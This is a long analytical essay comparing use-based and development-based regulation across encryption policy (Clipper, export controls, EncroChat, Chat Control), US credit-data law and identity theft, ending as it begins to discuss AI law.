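Blaze tested a prototype card called Tessera, which used the same system for computer data. He explained in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could replace the access field with a false one. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 passes as valid. At about 38 thousandths of a second per attempt, the card took 42 minutes on average to find one. The other party's chip then decrypted the message normally, while police who opened the access field found a meaningless key.

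The government's defenders had a reasonable reply. Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, who had evaluated the system for the government, told the New York Times (1994) that the flaw did not undermine Clipper. An AT&T spokesman, in an article archived by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said telephone users, unlike Tessera users, could not get at the access field. In any case, few people would wait 42 minutes to place a call.

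Clipper's larger weakness was that nobody had to use it. In its reply to Blaze, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) stressed that the scheme was "strictly voluntary" for private buyers. A drug dealer could buy a different phone or use PGP, a free e-mail encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Government papers that a privacy group later obtained show that the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department expected the approach to work only if a law required it in all encryption products. The administration never got such a law. Private customers did not want a secret cipher whose keys the government held, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

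### Export controls and code as speech

Meanwhile the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. Software with short keys was easier to export, so Netscape made an international version of its browser with 40-bit keys and an American one with 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one 40-bit session in eight days using the idle time of about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines.

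The rules also covered publication. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech that the First Amendment protects. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed by two votes to one that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on speech before publication.

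*Bernstein v. United States* did not settle whether code is protected speech, though it is often cited as if it had. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code that cryptographers use to exchange ideas, and declined to say that all software is speech. In 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but left the government room to regulate what code does. Whether an AI model's weights count as speech is a separate question, since people can't read them as they read source code.

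In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Publishers of open source code only had to notify the government. Lawsuits and lost sales contributed to the change. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers did not depend on American products.

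In 2015 researchers showed, in attacks called FREAK and Logjam, that an eavesdropper could trick modern browsers and websites into using the short "export-grade" keys that many of them still supported. The export rules were meant to keep strong encryption from foreign adversaries, but fifteen years after their repeal they were still exposing ordinary users, including Americans, to theft.

### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

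The FBI renewed its demand for access in 2014. Fifteen computer scientists, including Blaze, wrote the best-known reply, and many of them had opposed similar plans in 1997. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined "exceptional access", meaning any design that lets police with legal authority read encrypted data.

Modern messaging programs follow good engineering practice by constantly creating new keys and deleting the old ones, so a thief who steals a phone's current key cannot read last month's messages. This property is called forward secrecy. A company that must be able to decrypt old messages for police has to give it up, because somebody must keep the keys or a copy of the messages.

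Exceptional access also adds complexity. Every new part of a security system can contain a mistake, and the access mechanism would have to work with thousands of products. Outsiders could not easily test it if its use were secret. The NSA designed Clipper, for example, and a single researcher found the flaw in it.

Storing the keys also creates a risk, because any company or agency that holds keys to millions of phones becomes an attractive target for foreign spies. Abelson and colleagues point to the American government's personnel office, from which hackers had just stolen the records of more than 20 million people. Other governments would also demand access, and a company that had built a way in for the American and British governments would struggle to justify refusing it to the Chinese government.

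A requirement to build police access into phones affects every user, because they all run the same software. Manufacturers cannot install the weakness only on the phones of people who will later commit crimes. A warrant limits when police may use the access, but every phone has the weakness from the day it is sold.

Abelson and colleagues ask those who want safe access for a concrete technical proposal, and do not try to prove that such access is impossible. *Keys Under Doormats*, a notice by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, quotes their demand for answers to a detailed list of questions before anyone takes the idea seriously. In a shorter version, Neumann and colleagues add that police predicted disaster when the plans of the 1990s failed and then found better ways to obtain far more data. The paper's case rests on engineering experience, and it gives no estimate of how likely a breach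 would be or how much crime access would prevent.

### Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In autumn 2024 the public learned that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had spent months inside those networks. By the end of the year, the White House had counted at least nine affected companies.

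In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn something about whom American investigators were watching, which could be more useful to it than the calls.

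The Salt Typhoon intrusion supports the central warning of *Keys Under Doormats*, and it had a precedent. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on the wiretapping function in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. But the Salt Typhoon case does not show that the wiretap rules caused the intrusion. The hackers got in partly through old flaws in network equipment and stolen passwords. They could have taken call records from a network with no wiretap function, and end-to-end encryption would not have hidden those records. A store of decryption keys kept offline would also be harder to reach than a wiretap system, which must be connected to the network to work.

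Afterwards, CISA told people whom foreign spies were likely to target, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. The FBI had argued for a decade that such services should give police access, but the safest services for officials were now those without it.

### Getting into one phone

The most famous clash between police and an encryption provider followed an attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. A married couple killed 14 people, and police recovered an iPhone that belonged to the husband's employer. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to remove this protection. Apple refused, saying that anyone who obtained the software could use it on other iPhones.

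The court never decided who was right. The day before the hearing, the FBI announced that an outside party might be able to unlock the phone, and a week later it said it had accessed the data. Senator Dianne Feinstein said the method cost 900,000 dollars. News reports at the time said that investigators had found nothing significant on the phone. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that one FBI unit had not asked its outside suppliers for help until shortly before the government went to court, although one of them had nearly finished a method for unlocking the phone.

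### EncroChat and ANOM

Police have had larger successes against phone networks that served mainly criminals. EncroChat, a European company, sold modified phones with encrypted messaging for about 1,000 euros each, plus 1,500 euros for six months of service. According to OCCRP's *Encrochat Encrypted Phone Service Busts Result in 6.5K Arrests, €900M Seized* (2023), an inquiry began in 2017 after police kept finding the phones in operations against organised crime.

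French investigators found the company's servers in northern France and used them to plant software on the phones. The software copied messages before the phone encrypted them or after it decrypted them, so the police never had to break the encryption. For about two months in 2020, they read many messages "over the shoulder of the unsuspecting senders," in the words of Eurojust (2020), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

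Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) reports that by June 2023 the operation against EncroChat had led to 6,558 arrests, including 197 of "high value targets", and the seizure of close to 900 million euros. eucrim's *Results of EncroChat Take-Down* (2023) adds that courts had by then imposed 7,134 years of prison, and that investigators had analysed 115 million conversations among an estimated 60,000-plus users. That is roughly one arrest for every nine users, a very high chance of arrest for organised crime. Police also say the messages helped them prevent attempted murders and violent attacks, as Corder (2023) reports for the Associated Press, though outsiders cannot check how many.

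Defence lawyers object that French police copied everyone's messages without suspecting anyone in particular, and that defendants cannot test whether the evidence is complete because France has kept the method secret. In Britain, courts may not use intercepted calls as evidence, but the Court of Appeal allowed the EncroChat messages in 2021 because police had taken them from storage on the phones rather than in transit. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that a German prosecutor could request the messages from France without a judge's approval. It added that a court must exclude evidence that is likely to decide the case if the defendant has no effective chance to comment on it.

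The FBI went further and ran a phone network itself. In 2018 an informant who was developing a new encrypted phone, ANOM, offered it to the bureau. He sold it through distributors criminals already trusted, and a copy of each message secretly went to a server the police could read. By the time police ended the operation in June 2021, more than 12,000 devices had gone to some 300 criminal groups in over 100 countries. Police had read 27 million messages, arrested more than 800 people, and seized over eight tonnes of cocaine and 250 firearms.

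ANOM raised other legal problems. The FBI relied on another country's court order to collect the messages, and American search law kept its agents from reading messages from phones in the United States. Defendants in Australia argued that the copying was an illegal interception. A South Australian appeal court rejected that argument in 2024, and the federal parliament then passed an Act confirming that the police had acted lawfully.

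ANOM was a back door, but it avoided the main objection in *Keys Under Doormats* because it affected almost no innocent people. Its distributors sold the phones to people whom other criminals vouched for. A back door in the iPhone could not be limited in this way, because anyone can buy one.

### The line at Phantom Secure

The informant behind ANOM was available because of an earlier case against Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold BlackBerry phones after removing the camera, microphone and browser. New customers needed an introduction from an existing one, and the company would remotely delete a phone's contents if police seized it. Its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, told undercover agents posing as drug traffickers that the company had made the phones for drug trafficking too. American police arrested him in March 2018. He pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy and was sentenced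 to nine years in prison in May 2019.

Ramos sold encryption, but his crime was knowingly helping traffickers, in the way the Supreme Court later described in Mexico's suit against gun makers. Apple and Signal also know that some of their users are criminals, but they offer their products to everyone on the same terms and do nothing special to help criminals. The prosecution therefore fits the argument for punishing misusers, extended to a supplier who knowingly helped them.

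Criminals quickly replaced each network. After police broke up Sky ECC in March 2021, the number of active phones on ANOM, a rival network that the police owned, rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000, according to an FBI affidavit.

### Britain's notices to Apple

Britain has sought access to data in Apple's iCloud storage service through a technical capability notice. Ministers can serve these notices under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to require a company to keep the ability to help investigators. The notice to Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting. By default, Apple holds the keys to a user's backups and photos and can give police the contents. With the option on, only the user's devices hold the keys.

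News of the notice leaked in February 2025, and Apple stopped offering the option in Britain. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that Britain is said to have withdrawn that notice and later issued a second, which is believed to apply only to the UK. In November 2026, new British users still could not turn the option on, though people everywhere else could. Apple says it will require existing British users to turn it off but has set no deadline.

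The government refused for almost two years to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that one did and found no proof that doing so would harm national security. They said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act may not let ministers regulate the security a company offers, and that the interference with privacy goes further than its aim requires.

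The spokesperson whom Martin quotes answered that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain the help it has given for years. This argument has some force, because most iCloud users never turned the option on, and police could already obtain their data through Apple. But as a result of the notice, everyone in Britain lost the option, including people with good reason to fear hackers. A criminal who wants to keep files from police can still encrypt them with a free program before uploading them.

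### The EU's plan to scan messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to search for child-abuse material. Critics call it "Chat Control". A company can't search messages it can't read, so an encrypted service would have to scan them on the user's phone before encryption, a method called client-side scanning. Many cryptographers regard this as a way around encryption. Supporters say it leaves encryption intact because only a match produces a report.

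For three years, governments could not agree on the proposal. In November 2025, a Danish compromise removed compulsory scanning and the scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages, Euronews (2025) reported. Companies could still scan other messages voluntarily. The temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning lapsed on 3 April 2026. The member states approved its revival on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The revived law runs until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted services.

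Parliament and the governments are still negotiating the permanent law. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), also by the anoni.net community, at least nine governments want companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Parliament would allow searches only of particular suspects, with prior approval, and only for known images.

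The error rate of scanning depends on the kind of material it looks for. A program that looks for known images of child abuse compares digital fingerprints and is rarely wrong. A program that looks for new images or grooming has to classify pictures and conversations by their content, which is less reliable. Suppose people send a billion pictures a day. If fingerprint matching wrongly flags one in a million, it makes 1,000 mistakes a day. If the other program wrongly flags one in a thousand, it makes a million, and somebody has to look at all those private pictures or send them to the police unseen.

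Negotiators had provisionally agreed by June 2026 to leave encrypted messages out of the scanning rules. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the Irish government, which chairs the talks for the member states, then proposed deleting the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The proposal leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association warns that the deletion could permit client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators had scheduled a round for 8 December 2026 that they hoped would be the last.

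### Which offenders an access rule would reach

The argument for punishing misusers is stronger for encryption than for guns. A gun shop can turn away a buyer with a violent record, but a weakness in a messaging program affects every user. Misusers can also switch to another product. Bruce Schneier and two colleagues counted 865 encryption products in 2016, many of them free and 546 from outside the United States. Most importantly, encryption prevents crime. It protects bank payments, medical records and the officials whom CISA advised to use it, so a rule that weakens it can increase total misuse.

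Supporters of police access have a good answer to the objection that offenders would switch to other apps. Companies have openly scanned unencrypted messages for years, and they still file millions of reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. Some of those reports concern people who shared an image out of outrage or ignorance, but the volume is evidence that many offenders use whatever app is already on their phone. If so, Meta's decision in December 2023 to make end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger protects more offenders than Signal does. A rule that applied only to a few very large companies could help police catch those offenders, even if it didn't help them catch careful drug traffickers.

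Police cannot simply repeat the EncroChat hack on WhatsApp, where nearly all of the billions of users are innocent. They would have to find each suspect by other means and then hack suspects one at a time. Hacking also puts the public at risk, because it works only while a security flaw stays open, which gives police a reason not to tell the manufacturer about it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used a tool leaked from the NSA, disabled computers in some 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Anyone who prefers hacking to mandatory access has to count this kind of harm among its disadvantages.

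In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, responded to the demand for a concrete design by suggesting that a provider could secretly add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. The encryption would not change, and the provider would act only against a named target. The officials argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew of the scheme. Critics replied that every user's app would need the ability to hide a participant from the others in a chat, and that anyone who took control of the provider's system could then eavesdrop on any user.

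France still expects a technical solution. When it accepted the EU's interim law in July 2026, it objected to the broad wording of the exclusion for encrypted messages. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026), France asked legislators to wait for the Commission's expert group on encryption, which was due to propose a "technological roadmap" that November.

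## Credit data: rules on use and the fight against identity theft

A company that holds credit data sells it to one customer at a time and can ask who each customer is and what they want it for, whereas a weakness built into a phone affects everyone who owns one. American law has relied on those questions since 1970, so credit data offers a long record of what happens when a law focuses on how people use something dangerous.

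Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on more than 200 million Americans. Each file lists a person's name, addresses, date of birth and Social Security number, which the government issues to nearly every resident, along with their loans and credit cards, how much they owe and whether they pay on time. With this information, a lender can judge a stranger's application in seconds. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy lawyer at Berkeley and a sharp critic of the system, credits it in *How the Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulates Big Data* (2013) with letting people shop around for loans and with turning lenders' attention from applicants' morals to their finances.

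Many American companies treat knowledge of a Social Security number as proof of identity, so a thief can use the personal details in a credit file to pose as the victim. A lender then approves the loan because the victim has a good payment record. The thief takes the money, the unpaid debt appears in the victim's file, and the victim has to prove that someone else borrowed it.

### A law about purposes

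Before 1970 the bureaus also collected gossip. Hoofnagle describes files that recorded people's sexual orientation, their drinking and whether they lived with someone outside marriage, and investigators who invented damaging stories. Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allows a bureau to release a report only for purposes listed in the Act. These include deciding on a loan, a job application or an insurance policy, and meeting a legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer started.

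Credit bureaus have to enforce the list of permitted purposes. New customers must identify themselves, certify their purposes and promise to use the reports for nothing else. The bureaus must make a reasonable effort to verify who these customers are and what they intend, and must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt the stated purpose. Anyone who knowingly gets a report under false pretences faces up to two years in prison, and the consumer can sue them for at least $1,000.

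The Act regulates use partly by limiting who may have the data. If the law only punished misuse, a bureau could sell to anyone, and the police would have to find out afterwards which buyers had lied.

### Use or collection

In 2014 several prominent technologists proposed that all privacy law should centre on how data is used. Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that companies now gather data in so many ways that nobody can keep track of it or give meaningful consent. He added that limits on collection would prevent discoveries nobody can foresee. His example was a study that used old medical records to link autism to antidepressants in pregnancy. Later studies that compared siblings found little or no such link, which undermines his example but not his general point.

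Mundie wanted every piece of personal data to carry rules about its use, and every program to get permission under those rules before opening the data. Auditors would check the programs, and courts would punish violations as serious crimes, because a company can treat a fine as a business expense. Besides punishing misuse, his plan required verified identities for people, programs and computers, a heavy constraint on everyone who handles data.

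Two months later, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reached a similar conclusion in *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), which recommends that policy focus "more on the actual uses of big data and less on its collection". The council argued that stored data harms nobody until a program acts on it. When a company collects data, nobody can know what later analysis may reveal, so rules on collection have to rely on guesses. The council also thought that governments could enforce limits on collection only by severe and economically damaging means. Mundie belonged to the group that wrote the report, as did Eric Schmidt of Google, so the report lends Mundie's essay little independent support. Some people in AI policy now make a similar case for regulating the use of models rather than their development.

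*Data Minding*, a reply to Mundie in the same magazine, argued that a company cannot lose or abuse data it never had. In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions* (Schneier on Security, 2014), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the campaign against limits on data collection a lobbying effort by American business. He guessed that companies expected to loosen the rules on use once they had the data.

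Hoofnagle replied that the United States had already tried this approach with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. He judges that the act gave consumers more openness and fairer procedures but failed to make the credit bureaus accountable. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, sued all three bureaus for failing to answer their telephones. Experian and Trans Union alone had ignored more than a million calls. In a study of almost 3,000 reports on 1,000 people, conducted with the FTC, 26% of the participants had errors serious enough to affect their credit scores. For 5%, correcting the errors would have made borrowing cheaper.

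The bureaus also broke the rules on use. Equifax sold information about people who were late on their mortgages to a firm that resold it to marketers, some of whom the authorities had already pursued. Trans Union sold marketing lists and argued that the First Amendment protected the sales. It lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in 2002. But in 2011 the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing, so other companies can still make that argument.

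In *Comments on PCAST Report*, a letter to the US government, Hoofnagle (2014) argued that many companies cannot tell which employees looked at a customer's data, so they cannot tell how anyone used it. Hoofnagle added that PCAST treated analysis as separate from use, which would give companies a new defence in court.

Unanswered telephones and careless errors are not misuse by criminals, and Hoofnagle's essay doesn't show that limits on collection would have worked better. His best evidence for such limits comes from the Act, which is a law about use. A bureau must delete any disputed item it cannot verify, and rumours can rarely be verified, so the bureaus mostly stopped collecting them. In his account, this limit on collection produced the Act's clearest success.

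France restricts credit data much more than the United States does. Its national register of consumer credit records only missed payments and similar problems, and in 2014 its Constitutional Council struck down a plan to record everybody's consumer loans, which would have covered more than 12 million people. A thief who obtains the French register learns much less than one who gets into an American credit bureau, but a French lender also learns less and cannot see from the register that an applicant already has five loans.

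### ChoicePoint

ChoicePoint was one of the largest American data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. It supplied more than 50,000 businesses with data such as Social Security numbers and credit histories. In 2005 it acknowledged that thieves had obtained the records of more than 163,000 people. The thieves had opened accounts as customers, so they did not need to hack anything.

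When the FTC announced its settlement with ChoicePoint in January 2006, it said the company had approved applicants who lied about their credentials, gave commercial mail drops as business addresses, and used public fax machines to apply for several supposedly separate companies. Police had sent ChoicePoint subpoenas that pointed to fraud as early as 2001, but according to the agency, the company still did not tighten its checks.

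The company paid 10 million dollars in civil penalties, then the largest in the FTC's history, and 5 million to compensate consumers, a total of about 92 dollars for each person affected. The settlement also required it to verify who its customers were, visit some of their premises and audit how they used the reports. The Act had already required reasonable checks, but the FTC enforced that duty only after the harm.

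Courts also punished the thieves. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that a federal judge gave Adedayo Benson 66 months in prison for the earlier of two thefts from ChoicePoint. Olatunji Oluwatosin, the thief in the later case, got 16 months in a first prosecution and ten years in a second, along with an order to repay 6.5 million dollars, according to the Associated Press' *Nigerian national sentenced in ChoicePoint ID theft case* (2006). These sentences were severe, but ChoicePoint kept approving applicants with false papers while police and prosecutors pursued individual thieves, so imprisoning one impostor did not stop others.

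The FTC reported in 2009 that the thefts had led to at least 800 cases of identity theft, about one for every 200 people affected. That is a minimum, since victims rarely learn where a thief found their details. According to the same announcement, ChoicePoint switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases in April 2008 and did not notice for four months. During that time, someone searched the database for 30 days and reached the records of 13,750 people. The FTC fined the company 275,000 dollars. It described the intruder only as an unknown person, so there was nobody to prosecute.

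### An investigator from Singapore

Hieu Minh Ngo ran an identity theft service from his home in Vietnam. KrebsOnSecurity (2014), a news site by the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that he posed as a private investigator in Singapore to open an account with Court Ventures, a California company that collected court records. Court Ventures had an agreement with another broker, US Info Search, that let each firm's customers search the other's data. This gave Ngo access to Social Security numbers, dates of birth and other details for about 200 million Americans. He resold searches to more than 1,300 customers, who ran about 3.1 million of them in 18 months.

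Experian bought Court Ventures in March 2012 and took over its customers, including Ngo. He kept paying by wire transfer from Singapore for almost ten more months. Experian found out from the US Secret Service.

Experian disputes parts of this story. Writing for the company in *The Facts on Court Ventures and Experian*, Tschopp (2014) stressed that the data belonged to US Info Search and that nobody had entered an Experian database. He called the figure of 200 million false and said the true number was much lower. KrebsOnSecurity (2014) replied that Ngo could reach the records of 200 million people, while his customers had looked up a few million. The two claims are compatible, and a few million is still a large number.

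US Info Search gave its own account in *Pointing fingers Thursday edition* (2014), on a site that tracks data breaches. It said it had rejected Ngo when he first applied to it directly, and that it turned down about four in five applicants. If so, its checks worked, but he got the same data through a less careful partner. Vetting protects a dataset only as well as the least careful company that sells access to it, which also matters for AI providers that check their customers' identities.

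Secret Service agents lured Ngo to Guam with a fake business deal and arrested him. In July 2015 a judge sentenced him to 13 years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Vietnamese National Sentenced to 13 Years in Prison* reports that he made nearly 2 million dollars. Criminals filed false tax returns worth 65 million dollars in the names of 13,673 people whose details he had sold. That fraud was more than 30 times his earnings, so he could never have paid for it.

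The prosecution did more good than an ordinary identity theft case because it closed a shop that supplied over a thousand thieves. In that respect it resembles the operation against EncroChat. But agents had to trick Ngo into travelling to American territory, and a more cautious seller would not have gone.

The supplier paid much less. Consumers filed a class action against Experian days after the sentencing (KrebsOnSecurity, 2015). In November 2022, a decade after the Secret Service's warning, the company agreed to a $1 million settlement with the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia. The payment was under 2% of the value of the false tax returns. Experian also promised to vet third parties more strictly before giving them personal information. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Settlement with Court Ventures, Inc* (2022) explains that the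 complaint was about Experian's failure to warn the people affected, so the payment was not for the sales themselves.

### A thief's chance of conviction

Congress made identity theft a federal crime in its own right in 1998. The Identity Theft and Assumption Deterrence Act covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's identifying details to commit a crime, and allows up to 15 years in prison for the more serious cases. It also required the FTC to record victims' complaints. A 2004 law created the offence of aggravated identity theft. When someone uses another person's identity while committing one of a list of other felonies, such as bank fraud, the judge must add two years in prison to any sentence for that felony.

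When Ngo went to prison, a senior Justice Department official said that criminals saw the trade in stolen identities as "a low-risk, high-reward proposition". The table compares the FTC's count of identity theft reports with federal convictions for aggravated identity theft.

| Year | Identity theft reports to the FTC | Federal convictions for aggravated identity theft | Reports per conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
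| 2017 | 371,000 | 1,043 | 360 |
| 2021 | 1.4 million | about 610 | 2,300 |
| 2025 | 1.3 million | 561 | 2,300 |

The 2017 conviction figure comes from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Section 1028A Aggravated Identity Theft Offenses*, and the 2025 figure comes from its *Aggravated Identity Theft*. The 2021 figure is calculated from the percentage change given in the latter. The Commission counts by fiscal year, which begins in October. Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* gives the latest number of identity theft reports, up from the 1.1 million that the FTC counted in 2024.

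Between 2017 and 2021, reports of identity theft almost quadrupled while convictions fell by about two-fifths. Some of the growth in reports came from fraud against pandemic unemployment benefits. The Supreme Court narrowed the offence of aggravated identity theft in *Dubin v. United States* in 2023, but most of the fall in convictions had already happened.

A thief's chance of conviction is higher than the ratio of one conviction for every 2,300 reports suggests, because a single thief may have hundreds of victims. If each thief caused 100 reports, there would be about 13,000 thieves a year, and with 561 convictions each would have roughly a 4% chance of being convicted. The table also leaves out state cases and federal cases under other laws, including cases where prosecutors dropped the aggravated charge in a plea bargain. If the omitted convictions outnumbered those in the table by nine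 to one, there would still be only one conviction for every 230 reports.

Many victims never tell the FTC, which makes the real odds of a conviction lower. A Justice Department survey estimated that 23.9 million people suffered identity theft in a single year around 2021, or about 39,000 for each conviction that year. Most had only an existing card or account misused, which banks usually put right.

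The average sentence in the 2025 cases was 54 months, including time for other crimes. Dividing the total prison time by 1.3 million reports gives about 17 hours per reported theft. The imaginary thief who causes 100 reports would have an expected sentence of a little over two months. The two years added to sentences since 2004 have not visibly made up for such low odds of punishment. New cases may become rarer. TRAC's *Aggravated identity theft*, from a research group that tracks federal enforcement, lists only 50 prosecutions in the first half of fiscal 2026, though its count is probably low because it sorts cases by their main charge.

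### Freezing the file

In 2017 hackers stole the details of about 147 million people from Equifax. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, but American police cannot arrest them in China. The rules on permissible purposes did not prevent the theft either, because the hackers never applied to be customers.

Congress reacted in May 2018 with a law that made stolen data harder to use, rather than trying to catch thieves or keep the data from them. Since that September, anyone in the United States has been able to freeze their credit file for free, which stops the bureau from showing it to new lenders. Few lenders approve an application without seeing the file, so even a thief who knows every detail about the victim usually cannot open an account. The owner can lift the freeze online or by telephone, and the bureau must comply within an hour.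 Some states had required bureaus to offer freezes for years, but the bureaus could often charge about 10 dollars each time.

A credit freeze is very precise because it burdens only the people who choose it, and only when they want to borrow. It also works against thieves whom the police will never identify or reach. But as long as few people use freezes, some of the harm moves to other people, because thieves who want to open new accounts look for victims without one.

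Few people freeze their credit. In a 2021 survey by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American charity that helps victims, only 3% of those who had received notice of a data breach said they froze their credit afterwards. Three separate bureaus hold files, so freezing them all takes three requests. Congress could have frozen every file by default, which would have protected people who never think about it. But this would also have added a step to every loan application and caused trouble for borrowers who had lost their passwords.

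Freezes also don't protect existing accounts, and they would not have stopped Ngo's customers from filing false tax returns. The tax authority has a similar remedy for false returns. Since 2021, any taxpayer who can prove their identity has been able to get a six-digit number that changes every year, and the authority rejects any electronic return in their name that lacks it. Both measures are meant to work even when the stolen data is already public, because that data alone no longer serves as proof of identity.

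### The data-broker rule

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers "consumer reports", roughly information that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life and that the seller expects buyers to use for decisions about credit, jobs or insurance. Many brokers say they sell something else. Names, addresses and Social Security numbers from the top of a credit file, called credit header data, have usually counted as outside the Act. Ngo bought mostly this kind of identifying information, which is one reason prosecutors charged him with fraud and not with obtaining credit reports under false pretences.

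In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer finance, proposed to close this gap. Under its draft, any company that sold information about people's income, credit scores or debts would have had to follow the Act, whatever the company said the data was for. Credit header data would also have become a consumer report, so brokers could have sold it only for the purposes on the list. The regulator was worried about fraudsters, stalkers and foreign spies. In 2023 Duke University researchers had shown they could buy data on individual members of the American armed forces for as little as 12 cents a record.

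Brokers and financial firms objected that header data also helps to stop fraud. Banks check applicants' details against it, and specialist companies search it for signs of invented identities. A bank checking its own applicant would still have had a permissible purpose, but a company searching millions of records for suspicious patterns might not have. The regulator could have rewritten the draft to allow for such searches, but withdrew it in May 2025. Its acting director, Russell Vought, said that the rule was not necessary then and that the agency was revising its interpretation of the Act.

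The withdrawal left the question to Congress and the states. California now lets residents use one website to ask all registered data brokers to delete their personal information, and brokers have had to act on those requests since August 2026. The state exempts information covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so the requests do not affect credit files.

### Trigger leads

Congress has tightened the rules on trigger leads. When a mortgage lender requested an applicant's credit file, the credit bureau could sell notice of that request, known as a trigger lead, to competing lenders. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allowed this because it lets lenders buy lists of people to whom they will make a firm offer of credit, without asking those people first. Borrowers sometimes received dozens of calls within a day, some from callers who implied that they worked for the borrower's own lender.

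The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, which President Trump signed in September 2025, took effect in March 2026. A credit bureau may now sell a mortgage trigger lead only to a company that will make a firm offer. The company must also have the borrower's consent, have made or now manage the borrower's current mortgage, or be a bank or credit union where the borrower has an account.

Defenders of trigger leads said a call from a competitor could save a borrower thousands of dollars over the life of a loan. The new law keeps part of that benefit, but it favours companies that already know the borrower over newcomers who might offer a better rate. Callers who impersonated a lender were already breaking other laws, but Congress decided it was easier to stop the sale of leads to them than to find them afterwards.

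## AI law: regulating use and shielding developers

Mundie and PCAST wanted privacy law to focus on the use of data rather than its collection. Since 2023, investors, programmers and government officials have asked for a similar division in AI law, under the slogan "regulate use, not development". On this view, the law may forbid using a model for fraud or set rules for AI in hospitals, but it should not dictate how anyone trains or releases a model.

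### The case for regulating use

Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues from history in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but no special body of law tells manufacturers how to make hammers. American lawmakers also left alone the protocols that carry web pages and e-mail, and held people responsible for how they used them. Fraud is already a crime, whether or not it involves AI. Perault would therefore enforce existing laws, train prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI, and help agencies share information.

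He also argues that rules on building models would protect the leading companies from competition, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a start-up cannot. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and would gain if legislators agreed.

Jeremy Howard, who teaches AI through free online courses, had made a broader case two years earlier. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed government standards for the most capable models. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can make incapable of harm. He concedes that the only way to be sure people can't misuse a model is to withhold its weights and offer a narrow hosted service.

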